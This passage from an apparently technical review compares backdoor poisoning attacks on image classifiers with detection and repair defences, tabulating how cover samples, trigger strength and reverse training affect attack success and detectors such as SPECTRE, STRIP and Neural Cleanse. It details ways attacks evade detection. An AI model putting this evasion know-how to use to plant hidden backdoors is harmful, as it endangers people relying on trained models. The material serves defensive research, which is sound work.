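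Wang and colleagues report that SCAn works against their same-trigger baseline but detects fewer than 3% of cases for the two versions of CASSOCK whose trigger consists of target-class features. Such a trigger should look like ordinary variation.

However, both versions change the loss, so the attacker must control training. SCAn is meant for a victim who collects data and trains the model, and Wang and colleagues pair it with an attacker who cannot tamper with the model. The low detection rates may therefore not apply when a victim would use SCAn.

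### Making the clusters reappear

Peng and colleagues try to restore the separation by changing how the victim trains the model. They start from label smoothing, a common technique that replaces a label of 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others with

(1 − α)·y + α/K,

where y is the original label vector, K is the number of classes and α sets the strength. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the recorded class gets 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01.

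They show that this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

(α/K) · Σₖ (W_y − W_k)·R(x),

where W_k holds the final layer's weights for class k and R(x) is the latent vector. The penalty grows with the recorded class's lead over the others, so training reduces that lead. It pushes all images with the same label in the same direction, and this tends to make each class's cluster tighter. But if payload and clean samples get the same α, they move together and the gap between them hardly changes.

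LS2 gives each image its own smoothing strength, α. During the first ten passes through CIFAR-10, it records how far the score for the image's label exceeds the highest other score. Images with a larger average lead are easier to learn and get a larger α, which ranges from almost zero for the hardest images up to 0.2 for the easiest. In the adaptive attacks, payload samples are harder to learn than clean ones, so they get less smoothing and the penalty moves them by a different amount.

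Unequal smoothing alone can create clusters. Peng and colleagues randomly divided each CIFAR-10 class in half and trained with α = 0.1 for one half and 0.7 for the other. Each class then split visibly into two clusters.

The following elimination rates are for CIFAR-10, with 150 payload samples per attack.

| Defence | Attack | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | LS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | Adaptive-Blend | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
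| Activation Clustering | Adaptive-Patch | 0.7% | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | Adaptive-Blend | 0.7% | 33.3% | 72.7% |
| Spectral Signatures | Adaptive-Patch | 5.3% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| SCAn | Adaptive-Blend | 11.3% | 13.3% | 72.7% |
| SCAn | Adaptive-Patch | 6.0% | 32.0% | 54.7% |
| SPECTRE | Adaptive-Blend | 2.6% | 66.7% | 82.0% |
| SPECTRE | Adaptive-Patch | 4.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |

With SPECTRE and LS2, the success rate after retraining was 2.4% for Adaptive-Blend and 2.5% for Adaptive-Patch, even though about 30 payload samples remained in the data each time. LS2 hardly improved Activation Clustering. Peng and colleagues think its clustering method is too simple to pick out such a small group.

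Ordinary label smoothing achieves most of the improvement for SPECTRE, but individual smoothing rates still seem worthwhile because uniform smoothing made SPECTRE worse against some other attacks. Against SIG, a clean-label attack with a wave pattern as its trigger, ordinary smoothing raised the success rate after SPECTRE from 0.5% to 73.3%. With LS2, the rate stayed at 0.5%.

Regularisation samples may even help LS2, which relies on the payload being hard to learn. They contradict the payload samples, which should make the payload harder to learn. An attacker who knew this would look for payload samples that are as easy to learn as clean ones.

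Peng and colleagues tried one such attack, a version of SIG that puts only part of the wave pattern in each training image. With half of the pattern showing, SPECTRE and LS2 removed 60.0% of the payload, and the attack's success rate, already low at 41.7%, fell to 12.5%. The attack used triggered images from the target class only, so none of them acted as regularisation samples. It is still unknown how well LS2 would work against an attack that combined easy payload samples with regularisation samples.

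### Measuring separation somewhere else

A defender can also leave the training unchanged and measure something other than distance in the last layer. Payload samples may be easier to recognise in the intermediate layers than in the last one. *TED++* (2025) describes payload samples that gradually drift away from the normal region of their class as they pass through the layers, and later come close to it again. If that is typical, a defence that uses only the final latent vectors checks for the attack where it is relatively well hidden.

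*Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures each training image's influence on the model's parameters, because two images with similar latent vectors could still have pulled the parameters in different directions during training. The silhouette score was on average 122% higher with this measure than with latent vectors. The average attack success rate after defence was 3.8%, compared with 47.2% when the defences used latent vectors.

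These averages cover eight attacks and three datasets, so they could hide a weak result on one attack. If the average increase applied to the adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, it would raise their silhouette scores from 0.11 and 0.09 to about 0.24 and 0.19. Both would still be below the 0.26 of the ordinary blended attack, which SPECTRE could defend against but SCAn and Activation Clustering could not.

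Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, inspect a finished model instead of a dataset. They have in mind a developer who downloads a model from an untrusted source and has no training images at all. Their measure asks how strongly one class's latent vector dominates another's when the two are mixed. For vectors v_b and v_k from classes b and k, it is the smallest β for which the model classifies

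(1 − β)·v_b + β·v_k

as class k. They take these vectors from roughly the middle of the network, not from just before the final layer.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a mixture's scores are the weighted average of its components' scores. If v_b gives class b 10 points and v_k gives class k 10 points, the classes tie at β = 0.5. If v_b instead gives class b 20 points, the tie moves to β = 2/3, so class b scores higher over most of the range. If v_b gives class b only 5 points, the tie moves to β = 1/3, and class k scores higher over most of the range.

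In a clean CIFAR-10 model, the averages for two classes were 0.52 and 0.44. An ordinary patch backdoor raised the target class's average to 0.65, as expected if the trigger had a dominant signal. Adaptive-Patch lowered it to 0.35. The regularisation samples seem to have worked as designed, since the trigger no longer dominated. But the payload's vectors became unusually weak, and a defence that looks for both abnormally high and abnormally low values can detect that too.

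BARBIE works without images by searching for latent vectors that give each class a high score, with and without suppressing the other classes. It checks whether measurements from these vectors fall within the range found in clean models. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, Imagenette and GTSRB, it detected between 99.6% and 100% of the models backdoored with Adaptive-Patch or Adaptive-Blend. It wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 3.7% of clean models.

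Backdoors limited to a source class were harder to detect. With a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, BARBIE detected 84.0% of the source-specific models, compared with 97.6% of the source-agnostic ones. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried to make source-specific versions of the two adaptive attacks, but these had success rates of only 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 3.5% on GTSRB.

BARBIE does not identify payload samples, so a victim with a poisoned dataset would learn only that the resulting model is unsafe. The victim would also need clean models to establish the normal range. The experiments used 60 per dataset, with the same training data and architecture as the suspicious model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues report that the method still works when clean models are scarce or not fully trustworthy. A platform that distributes models could probably obtain clean models, but a company whose only training data may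 be poisoned would find it harder.

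## How the share of cover samples changes attack success, false triggering and detection

Most of the experiments described so far used a fixed number of cover samples. The papers on TaCT, CASSOCK, Adaptive-Blend and the mixed-label attack also report experiments that varied this number and kept the payload the same. Adding cover samples did not reduce TaCT's attack success but reduced Adaptive-Blend's by more than a third, so the results seem at first to disagree.

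### Converting the figures to cover ratios

Tang and colleagues give payload and cover samples as percentages of the training set, while Qi and colleagues give numbers of images. Yang, Miller and Kesidis, who proposed the mixed-label attack, use three percentages of the training set: the dirty poisoning rate (triggered images with false labels), the clean poisoning rate (triggered images with correct labels) and the overall poisoning rate (the sum of the two).

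All of these convert to cover ratios. With 2% payload, for example, 0.1% cover samples give a ratio of 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05, and 1% cover samples give 1/3.

CASSOCK's cover proportions are harder to convert into image counts. In this experiment, Wang and colleagues set the payload proportion to 10% and raised the cover proportion from 10% to 60%, but they describe the cover samples in two ways. In the text, the attacker modifies as many images from non-source classes as from the source class. On CIFAR-10, 10% would then mean 500 images for both groups, and 60% would mean 3,000. In the pseudocode, the attacker takes the percentage from all 40,000 images outside the source and target classes, so 10% would be 4,000 images and 60% would be 24,000, nearly half of the training set.

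| Attack and dataset | Payload samples | Cover samples | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT, GTSRB | About 800 | About 40 to 400 | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| Mixed-label, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 to 150 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Adaptive-Blend, CIFAR-10 | 150 | 0 to 450 | 0 to 0.75 |
| CASSOCK, CIFAR-10 (text) | 500 | 500 to 3,000 | 0.50 to 0.86 |
| CASSOCK, CIFAR-10 (pseudocode) | 500 | 4,000 to 24,000 | 0.89 to 0.98 |

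### TaCT on GTSRB

TaCT needs very few cover samples. These are some of Tang and colleagues' results with one source class and 2% payload:

| Cover samples, share of training set | Cover ratio | Attack success | False triggering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 97.0% | 12.1% |
| 0.2% | 0.09 | 96.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.3% | 0.13 | 97.5% | 7.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.20 | 96.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.7% | 0.26 | 97.5% | 4.7% |
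| 1.0% | 0.33 | 98.0% | 4.7% |

False triggering falls most between no cover samples and the first row, which has about 40. In the paper's experiments without cover samples, the trigger sent 59.9% of all images to the target class with 600 payload samples from one class, and 63.2% with 1,000. With 800, the figure would presumably have been a little over 60%, so the first 40 or so cover samples seem to have removed about four fifths of the false triggering.

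False triggering stops falling at about 0.7% cover samples, but this may be due to how it is measured. If the measure also counts ordinary mistakes, these could make up most of the remaining 4.7%, and the table could not show whether adding more cover samples reduced the errors caused by the trigger.

The larger groups of cover samples may also have come from more classes, since the table's caption mentions "different cover labels". If so, the results combine the effect of more images with the effect of more classes.

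Attack success shows no trend at all. It stays between 96.3% and 98.0% throughout, even though the number of cover samples increases tenfold.

### Larger shares on CIFAR-10

Yang, Miller and Kesidis tested higher ratios with a small patch as the trigger and a fixed payload of 50 images from one source class. The last column shows how often their detector, which inspects a trained model, found the backdoor and identified the correct target class.

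| Cover samples | Cover ratio | Attack success | False triggering | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92.2% | 54.3% | 96% |
| 25 | 0.33 | 93.6% | 29.3% | 76% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 92.1% | 24.6% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.67 | 87.1% | 12.5% | 62% |
| 150 | 0.75 | 88.9% | 11.8% | 46% |

Attack success stays steady up to a ratio of 0.5 and is three to five points lower at higher ratios. The extra cover samples may not have caused this drop, because it is small and success is slightly higher at 0.75 than at 0.67.

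Detection falls much further, from 96% to 46%, while the backdoor still works on almost nine in ten source images. Individual steps in the last column mean little, because each percentage comes from only 50 attempts, five on each of ten models. The difference between 70% and 62%, for example, is four detections.

Wang and colleagues found a clearer trade-off when they raised CASSOCK's cover proportion from 10% to 60%. Attack success and false triggering both fell, and clean accuracy rose slightly. This happened with all three versions of CASSOCK and with the baseline. They suggest that the additional cover samples suppress the backdoor in the source class as well as in other classes, and improve clean accuracy by making the training data more varied.

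CASSOCK also reports the reverse experiment, with the cover proportion held at 10% and the payload raised from 10% to 60%. Attack success and false triggering both rose. Across the two experiments, changing the ratio of cover to payload samples in either direction improved one measure and worsened the other.

CASSOCK's text and pseudocode imply different numbers of cover samples, and TaCT's results make the smaller number seem more likely. In CASSOCK's main GTSRB experiments, with both proportions at 5%, the baseline had a false-trigger rate of 15.1%. For a source class of average size, the text implies about 46 cover samples and the pseudocode nearly 1,900. TaCT had a rate of 12.1% with about 40 cover samples and a much larger payload, so it would be surprising if the baseline had done worse with nearly 1,900. However, TaCT and CASSOCK used different triggers and networks.

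### Regularisation samples in Adaptive-Blend

Adaptive-Blend has no source class, so the relevant measures are attack success and detection. Qi and colleagues used 150 payload samples throughout and cleaned each dataset with SPECTRE.

| Regularisation samples | Ratio | Attack success | Payload removed by SPECTRE | Success after cleaning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
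| 50 | 0.25 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 0.50 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 0.57 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 250 | 0.63 | 70.4% | 0.0% | 68.5% |
| 300 | 0.67 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 350 | 0.70 | 60.9% | 0.0% | 68.7% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 58.0% | 0.0% | 64.0% |
| 450 | 0.75 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

Without a defence, each additional group of regularisation samples lowers attack success. Against SPECTRE, the first 150 or 200 regularisation samples help the attacker a great deal. Adding more brings no obvious benefit, because by then SPECTRE already removes none of the payload samples.

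The apparent optimum at 200 regularisation samples, where attack success peaks at 78.2%, may be partly chance. A defence should not make an attack more successful, yet the success rate without the defence is only 74.1%. From 200 regularisation samples upward, SPECTRE removed none of the payload, so retraining amounted to repeating the same attack. Even so, the success rates without the defence and after retraining differ by 2 to 8 points in those six rows, and the rate after retraining is higher in four of them. The peak is about nine points above its neighbours, not much more than this variation.

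SPECTRE may have helped the attack slightly by deleting some regularisation samples. It deletes images from only one class, which would contain about 20 of the 200 regularisation samples. Judging by the neighbouring rows, losing 20 would raise attack success by about one point.

SPECTRE removed none of the payload, which suggests, as with Adaptive-Patch, that it consistently cleaned the wrong class. The zeros also don't mean that the payload had become impossible to separate from the clean images of its class.

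### Why success falls in some attacks and not in others

One likely reason is that Adaptive-Blend gives contradictory labels to the same kind of image, so each added regularisation sample lowers the target-class probability a model should assign to such images to best fit the training data. TaCT and the mixed-label attack take their cover samples from outside the source class, so every triggered image from the source class has the target label. A model can therefore, in principle, fit all the triggered images without lowering attack success.

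The mixed-label attack can be compared with Adaptive-Blend at equal ratios on the same dataset. The table shows the percentage-point change in attack success relative to the same attack without correctly labelled triggered images.

| Cover ratio | Adaptive-Blend | Mixed-label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −12.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.67 | −23.4 | −5.0 |
| 0.75 | −32.5 | −3.3 |

This is consistent with contradictory labels being the main problem, but it is an inference from two separate papers. The attacks also differ in their triggers, networks and payload sizes, and Adaptive-Blend uses a weaker trigger in training than at test time. A cleaner test would move TaCT's cover samples into the source class, a few at a time, and leave everything else unchanged.

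Contradictory labels cannot explain the fall in CASSOCK's attack success, because its pseudocode excludes the source class from the cover samples. The most obvious difference from TaCT is the range of ratios. TaCT's series ends at 0.33, and CASSOCK's begins at 0.5 or 0.89, depending on how one reads the paper. TaCT's success might also have fallen if Tang and colleagues had tested ratios up to 0.8. The mixed-label results fit this idea, since any loss of success there appears only above 0.5.

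A high ratio could reduce attack success even without contradictions. As the scoring example showed, when the trigger is weaker, source-class features must be stronger to reach the threshold, so unusual pictures of the source class may miss it. The more cover samples there are, the more training discourages the model from assigning triggered images to the target class.

Cover samples also seem to lower attack success more on datasets that are harder to classify. Yang, Miller and Kesidis ran the mixed-label attack with seven source classes and a ratio of 0.5 on two other datasets, using four triggers on each. On GTSRB, adding the cover samples changed attack success by −0.9 to +2.0 points. On a 40-class subset of Tiny ImageNet, it lowered attack success by 4.5 to 13.4 points, depending on the trigger. An uncorrupted model classified 95% of clean images correctly on GTSRB and only 66% on Tiny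 ImageNet. Attack success also fell on the event-camera data, another dataset on which models often confuse the classes.

Favourable conditions therefore explain why TaCT's attack success barely changed with the share of cover samples. The labels did not contradict each other, payload samples outnumbered cover samples by at least two to one, and road signs are easy to tell apart. The result does not show that cover samples generally leave attack success intact.

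### The number of cover samples

The ratio alone does not predict false triggering well. At a ratio of 1/3, TaCT had about 400 cover samples and a false-trigger rate of 4.7%. At the same ratio, the mixed-label attack had 25 cover samples, or about three for each class they were meant to protect, and a false-trigger rate of 29.3%.

Other mixed-label experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that the number of cover samples matters too. The attacks below all used one source class and a ratio of 0.5.

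| Trigger | Cover samples | False triggering without cover samples | False triggering with cover samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 50 | 54.3% | 24.6% |
| Faint chessboard pattern | 100 | 58.4% | 24.4% |
| Blended patch | 1,000 | 41.8% | 6.5% |
| Single pixel | 1,500 | 36.4% | 4.3% |

False triggering fell by a little over half in attacks with 50 or 100 cover samples, and by about 85% in those with 1,000 or more. Some of this difference may be due to the triggers, because Yang, Miller and Kesidis chose the smallest number of payload samples that made each trigger work, and a trigger that needs 1,500 is probably harder to learn.

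Even a large number of cover samples does not always prevent false triggering. On Tiny ImageNet, where the blended patch needed a payload of 14% of the training set, an equal number of cover samples (about 2,800, far more than TaCT used on GTSRB) reduced false triggering from 83.3% to 20.1%.

### The number of payload samples

Keeping the ratio of regularisation samples to payload samples fixed doesn't guarantee a fixed level of stealth. Qi and colleagues increased the payload of their two adaptive attacks from 50 to 1,000 samples, with a proportional increase in regularisation samples. At around 1,000 payload samples, the defences began to find the payload much more easily. They think the trigger becomes so prominent in the data that the model learns a strong signal for it despite the regularisation samples. A payload of 1,000 would also make up about a sixth of all images with the target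 label, which gives a defence a much larger group to find.

Regularisation samples extend the range of payload sizes over which Adaptive-Blend stays hidden. With them, the defence removed less than 30% of the payload at sizes up to 200 samples, compared with more than 65% from 150 samples upward without them.

Using a small payload and no cover samples did not hide the ordinary blending attack, though an attacker might try this if a large payload is easy to find. The table compares this attack with two that have a cover ratio of 0.5.

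| Payload samples | Blending: success | Blending: removed by SPECTRE | Adaptive-Blend: success | Adaptive-Blend: removed by SPECTRE | TaCT: success | TaCT: removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.7% | 84.0% | 18.1% | 2.0% | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| 100 | 81.4% | 97.0% | 58.2% | 0.0% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| 150 | 89.0% | 96.4% | 76.5% | 6.9% | 95.1% | 100.0% |

SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of the blending attack's payload samples when there were only 50, and retraining reduced the attack's success rate to 8.7%. Adaptive-Blend needs enough payload samples to work but few enough to avoid detection. It stayed hidden at all three payload sizes, but with 50 payload samples it succeeded less than a fifth of the time.

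TaCT has the same ratio as Adaptive-Blend in every row, and SPECTRE removed all of TaCT's payload samples each time. When TaCT used Adaptive-Patch's weak patches, SPECTRE still removed 90.0% of the payload samples when there were 50 and 95.0% when there were 100.

### Whether cover samples count as poison

The papers differ on whether cover samples count as contaminated data. Tang and colleagues include them in the contamination rate, so 2% payload samples and 0.1% cover samples make 2.1% contamination. Qi and colleagues compare attacks with equal numbers of payload samples and do not count regularisation (cover) samples as malicious. They argue that these images could not implant a backdoor by themselves and do not cause latent separation. They also argue that equalising the totals by giving the other attacks more payload samples would be unfair, because a larger payload is easier to detect.

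SPECTRE removed nearly all of the payload in all five ordinary attacks, as in the earlier example of the blended attack with 300 payload samples. The main conclusion about SPECTRE therefore does not depend on the counting method.

The argument that a larger payload is easier to find has exceptions. When the payload rose from 150 to 300, the share that Spectral Signatures removed fell from 63.5% to 19.3% for ISSBA and from 87.8% to 72.3% for the input-aware attack.

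Whether cover samples should count toward the poisoning budget depends on what limits the attacker. If the limit is the number of images the attacker can get into the dataset, a cover sample takes up a place just as a payload sample does. Adaptive-Blend then seems to sacrifice more attack success than it does in the paper. Its 76.5% success rate is 12.5 points below that of a blending attack with the same number of payload samples, but 18.8 points below the 95.3% that the blending attack achieved with 300 payload samples.

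If the limit is on the number of false labels, only the payload counts toward it, because cover samples are correctly labeled. But cover samples still carry the trigger, so someone looking for a recurring sticker instead of wrong labels could notice them as easily as the payload. Their extra copies of the trigger might even give the attack away.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis avoid the problem by reporting the two kinds of poison separately. But their comparisons between the mixed-label attack and ordinary relabelling hold only the payload constant, so the mixed-label attack always has twice as many triggered images. For the patch on CIFAR-10, triggered images make up 0.2% of the training set instead of 0.1%, which an attacker could probably manage. For the blended patch on Tiny ImageNet, they make up 28% instead of 14%, and few outside contributors control that much of a dataset.

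### Lowering attack success on purpose

Adaptive-Blend loses some attack success as a side effect of hiding the payload. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) deliberately lower the attack success rate (ASR) to hide the backdoor. Their attacker controls all of the training and supplies the finished model. The attacker first implants an ordinary backdoor, then continues training on triggered images with their correct labels, a step called reverse training. The attacker measures the ASR after each pass through the data and stops training once it falls below a chosen limit.

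Reverse training uses images that carry the trigger and have correct labels, but the model sees them in a separate stage, after it has learned the backdoor. They are therefore not cover samples in a poisoned dataset, and someone who only contributes data could not arrange such a stage. A cover ratio would not be informative, because all the triggered images in the second stage have correct labels and the length of that stage determines how weak the backdoor becomes.

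Riaz and Yu tested four detectors, all of which recognised models with an ordinary backdoor but classified the weakened models as clean. One of the detectors, DeBackdoor, searches for a trigger that makes the model assign images to a particular class, and scores the best one it finds from 0 to 1. The table shows these scores, which are not the success rates of the attacker's own trigger.

| Dataset | Clean model | Ordinary backdoor | Weakened backdoor |
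|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| GTSRB | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The weakened models score slightly higher than the clean ones on all three datasets. A lower threshold might therefore catch some of them, but that depends on how much the scores of clean models vary.

A backdoor that rarely works is useful only if the attacker can find inputs that trigger it successfully. Riaz and Yu assume that the attacker keeps a copy of the model, tries many triggered images on it and submits one that succeeds. If the trigger alone is not enough, the attacker can adjust the image step by step until the model predicts the target class. This took about 2 steps on average for triggered images on a weakened model, compared with about 30 for ordinary images on a clean model.

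They take this as evidence that a bias towards the target class survives reverse training. However, the comparison changes both the model and the images, because the images on the weakened model had the trigger and those on the clean model did not. Triggered images on a clean model would have been a better control. Thirty steps also take little work for an attacker who has a copy of the model, so the backdoor may save little effort. Backdoor attacks do seem harder to undo. Reducing the colour depth of the images and blurring them undid 80% of the step-by-step attacks on ordinary images but almost none of the backdoor attacks.

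The definition of a weakened backdoor is also loose. It requires a success rate above zero and below the limit, but even an uncorrupted model will usually misclassify a few triggered images as the target class. A model could therefore still meet the definition after reverse training had completely removed its backdoor, and a detector that classified it as clean would be correct.

Reverse training closely resembles the unlearning step in Neural Cleanse and similar defences, but the attacker knows the exact trigger and stops early on purpose. A defender who stopped as soon as the attack success rate looked low might accidentally produce a very similar model.

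## Detection methods that do not look for clusters of representations

Cover samples help the attacker only if they weaken the signal that the detector measures. SPECTRE, which compares latent representations, removed all of TaCT's payload on CIFAR-10 and none of Adaptive-Patch's. For some of the methods below, however, TaCT is the harder attack to detect.

### Methods that expect the trigger to work on any image

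Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small pattern that moves images from all other classes into one class. TaCT's trigger is meant to work only on images from a single class, so a pattern that moves images from all the other classes into the target class has to be about as large as in a clean model.

Tang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on 1,376 GTSRB models infected with TaCT, each with one target class. It flagged 3,185 classes as suspicious, but only 89 of them were target classes, a precision of 2.8%. Flagging classes at random would have given a precision of 2.3%, since one class in 43 is the target. Neural Cleanse flagged 6.5% of the target classes (its recall) and 5.4% of the clean classes, so it barely distinguished between them.

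A separate experiment compared five models whose triggers worked on different shares of all images. The more widely a trigger worked, the smaller the pattern that Neural Cleanse found, and the pattern was small enough to be an outlier once the share reached 50%. TaCT's first 40 or so cover samples reduced false triggering to 12.1%, so very few should be enough to defeat Neural Cleanse.

Five models are too few to establish an exact threshold, but Yang, Miller and Kesidis found the same tendency on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse detected 94% of their patch backdoors when the trigger also worked on 54% of non-source images, and 48% when cover samples reduced that share to 25%. With a single-pixel trigger, cover samples reduced the share from 36% to 4%, and detection fell from 78% to 10%.

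STRIP checks individual inputs while the model is in use. It lays other images over the input and looks at the predictions for the resulting blends. A normal stop sign gives varied predictions, because the other pictures interfere with it. A strong trigger keeps pulling the blends to the target class. STRIP measures the variety by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of class k. If the model gives the target 0.97 and one other class 0.03, H is about 0.13. If it divides the probability equally among four classes, H is about 1.39. STRIP flags inputs whose average entropy is unusually low.

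In TaCT, the trigger works only on images with features of the source class, and overlaying other pictures partly destroys those features. The model's predictions for blends of a triggered image therefore vary almost as much as its predictions for blends of a clean one.

SentiNet cuts out the part of an image that most influences the prediction, pastes it onto other images and counts how many the model then misclassifies. A trigger that works only on stop signs will cause few misclassifications. Tang and colleagues gave SentiNet the exact trigger so that it could not fail by cutting out the wrong region.

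The table shows each method's false-positive rate when the method is set to detect 95% of the attacks. Random guessing would give a rate of 95%.

| Method | GTSRB, source-agnostic | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, source-agnostic | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| SentiNet | 0.1% | 82.6% | 0.0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| STRIP, source class known | – | 54.2% | – | 11.3% |

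STRIP did better on CIFAR-10 than on GTSRB, probably because one in ten of its randomly chosen overlay images comes from the source class, compared with about one in 43 on GTSRB. Such an image adds source-class features instead of diluting them. In the last row, Tang and colleagues took all the overlay images from the source class, although a real defender would not know which class that is. STRIP still wrongly flagged more than half of the clean road signs.

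They also tested ABS, which looks for a single neuron that can push images into one class. A TaCT trigger may activate several neurons, and features of the source class also contribute to the effect. On CIFAR-10, ABS had a false-positive rate of 64.3%. Of two methods that try to repair the model, one reduced TaCT's average success rate only from 76% to 74%, and the other only from 98% to 92%.

Tang and colleagues were proposing their own detector, SCAn, so their results call for some caution. But they ran the original code for Neural Cleanse and STRIP, and the advantages they gave STRIP and SentiNet make the failures more convincing.

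### Searching one pair of classes at a time

A defender who suspects a source-specific backdoor can use an extension of Neural Cleanse by Wang and colleagues, which looks for a separate pattern for every pair of source and target classes. A trigger that works only on stop signs should then show up as an unusually small pattern for one pair. The extension requires 90 searches instead of 10 on CIFAR-10, and 1,806 instead of 43 on GTSRB.

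Februus, which was also tested, repairs inputs while the model is in use. It finds the region that most influenced the prediction, removes it and fills the gap with a generative network. This can work even if the trigger has no effect on other images, so cover samples don't obviously remove the signal Februus relies on. They may make that signal less distinct, though, because the prediction also depends on source-class features.

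The first two columns show the share of infected models that the extended Neural Cleanse detected, out of 100 models for each attack and dataset. The last two show the share of triggered inputs that Februus repaired.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse by pairs, CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse by pairs, GTSRB | Februus, CIFAR-10 | Februus, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trigger (baseline) | 41% | 46% | 60.8% | 57.2% |
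| Faint payload, opaque cover | 22% | 25% | 27.1% | 25.2% |
| Target-class features | 0% | 0% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Combined | 0% | 0% | 5.7% | 4.2% |

The baseline uses cover samples, so the first row shows that they do not fully protect an attack from a defender who searches pairs of classes. Wang and colleagues do not give the corresponding false alarm rates, so the detection rates are hard to judge. Some ordinary classes, such as two speed limits, are so similar that a small pattern makes even a clean model classify one as the other. With 1,806 pairs to compare, a few will look suspicious by chance.

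The rows differ because of the trigger and, in the last two, because of a changed training loss. Wang and colleagues think that a faint trigger is harder to reconstruct, and that a trigger made of target-class features leaves no separate shortcut for the search to find. Such features should also be hard for Februus to pick out, since they resemble those the model normally uses to recognise the target.

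To change the loss, the attacker must train the model. This threat model fits Neural Cleanse and Februus better than it fits SCAn, because someone who buys a finished model can use Neural Cleanse to inspect it and Februus to filter its inputs.

Sun and colleagues report that Isolate Trigger, a defence from 2025, detects CASSOCK. The two papers share two authors, so the attack was probably reproduced faithfully. But CASSOCK dates from 2022, so its designers could not have adapted it to this defence.

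### Regularisation samples protect against different methods

Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch also use correctly labelled triggered images, but their triggers are meant to work on every class. The assumption behind Neural Cleanse and STRIP therefore still holds at test time. Qi and colleagues tested both detection methods on CIFAR-10, along with two ways of repairing a model.

Pruning repairs a model by removing neurons that are inactive on clean images, on the theory that the backdoor relies on them. In distillation, another repair method, the defender trains a copy of the model further on clean images and then trains the original to imitate the copy. Neural Cleanse can also repair a model through the unlearning step described earlier.

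| Defence | Measure | Blended picture | Adaptive-Blend | BadNets patch | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack success | 89.0% | 76.5% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success | 87.5% | 72.4% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Pruning | Attack success | 78.1% | 77.5% | 88.9% | 99.5% |
| Distillation | Attack success | 4.9% | 9.5% | 3.1% | 19.5% |
| STRIP on training data | Payload removed | 17.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% | 21.3% |
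| STRIP on test inputs | Triggered images caught | 14.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Neural Cleanse almost eliminated Adaptive-Patch but had almost no effect on Adaptive-Blend. The regularisation samples cannot explain the difference, because it is just as large between the two ordinary attacks. It is probably due to the size of the trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for small patterns such as a patch, and the blended picture doesn't stand out in that search because it covers the whole image.

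Distillation worked against both adaptive attacks, though less well than against the ordinary ones, and it lowered clean accuracy from more than 91% to about 81%. Pruning lowered accuracy at least as much and left all four backdoors largely intact.

Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the 1% of training images with the smallest loss, on the assumption that payload samples will be among them. It isolated no payload samples in either adaptive attack. But payload samples also made up only 0.4% of the isolated images for the ordinary blended attack and 4.2% for BadNets, so its failure should not be attributed to regularisation samples.

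The results for STRIP are the clearest sign that cover samples help attacks evade these methods. STRIP removed every BadNets payload sample from the training data but only 21.3% of Adaptive-Patch's. It removed 0.7% of Adaptive-Blend's payload samples, a smaller share than the nearly 10% of clean images it discarded. Adaptive-Patch also uses fainter and more varied patches in training, which may account for part of its lower removal rate.

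Adaptive-Patch loses this protection at test time, when the attacker uses two opaque patches. A trigger strong enough to work despite the regularisation samples also works under STRIP's overlays.

But the attacker can choose a weaker trigger, and Qi and colleagues tried several. STRIP wrongly flagged 10% of clean inputs in every case. The last column gives the possible range for the share of triggered images that both fool the model and evade STRIP, assuming the other two columns describe the same images.

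| Test-time trigger | Attack success | Caught by STRIP | Fools the model and gets past STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opaque patches | 97.5% | 99.0% | 0% to 1.0% |
| A different pair of patches | 86.5% | 70.0% | 16.5% to 30.0% |
| First pair, partly transparent | 59.7% | 35.0% | 24.7% to 59.7% |
| One patch | 25.6% | 5.3% | 20.3% to 25.6% |

The trigger with the highest success rate is the worst choice against this defence. Even a single patch, which fools the model only a quarter of the time, gets at least twenty times as many images past the defence as that trigger does.

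### Following an input through the layers

TED-LaST, by Mo and colleagues, also checks inputs one at a time, but it uses the model's intermediate layers. At each layer, it sorts a set of clean reference images by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. For a normal speed-limit sign, another speed-limit sign should rank at or near the top in most layers. A triggered stop sign presumably starts out among the stop signs and moves towards the speed-limit signs in later layers.

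Mo and colleagues measure this movement by adding up the changes in rank K from each layer to the next:

Σ |K(l+1) − K(l)|.

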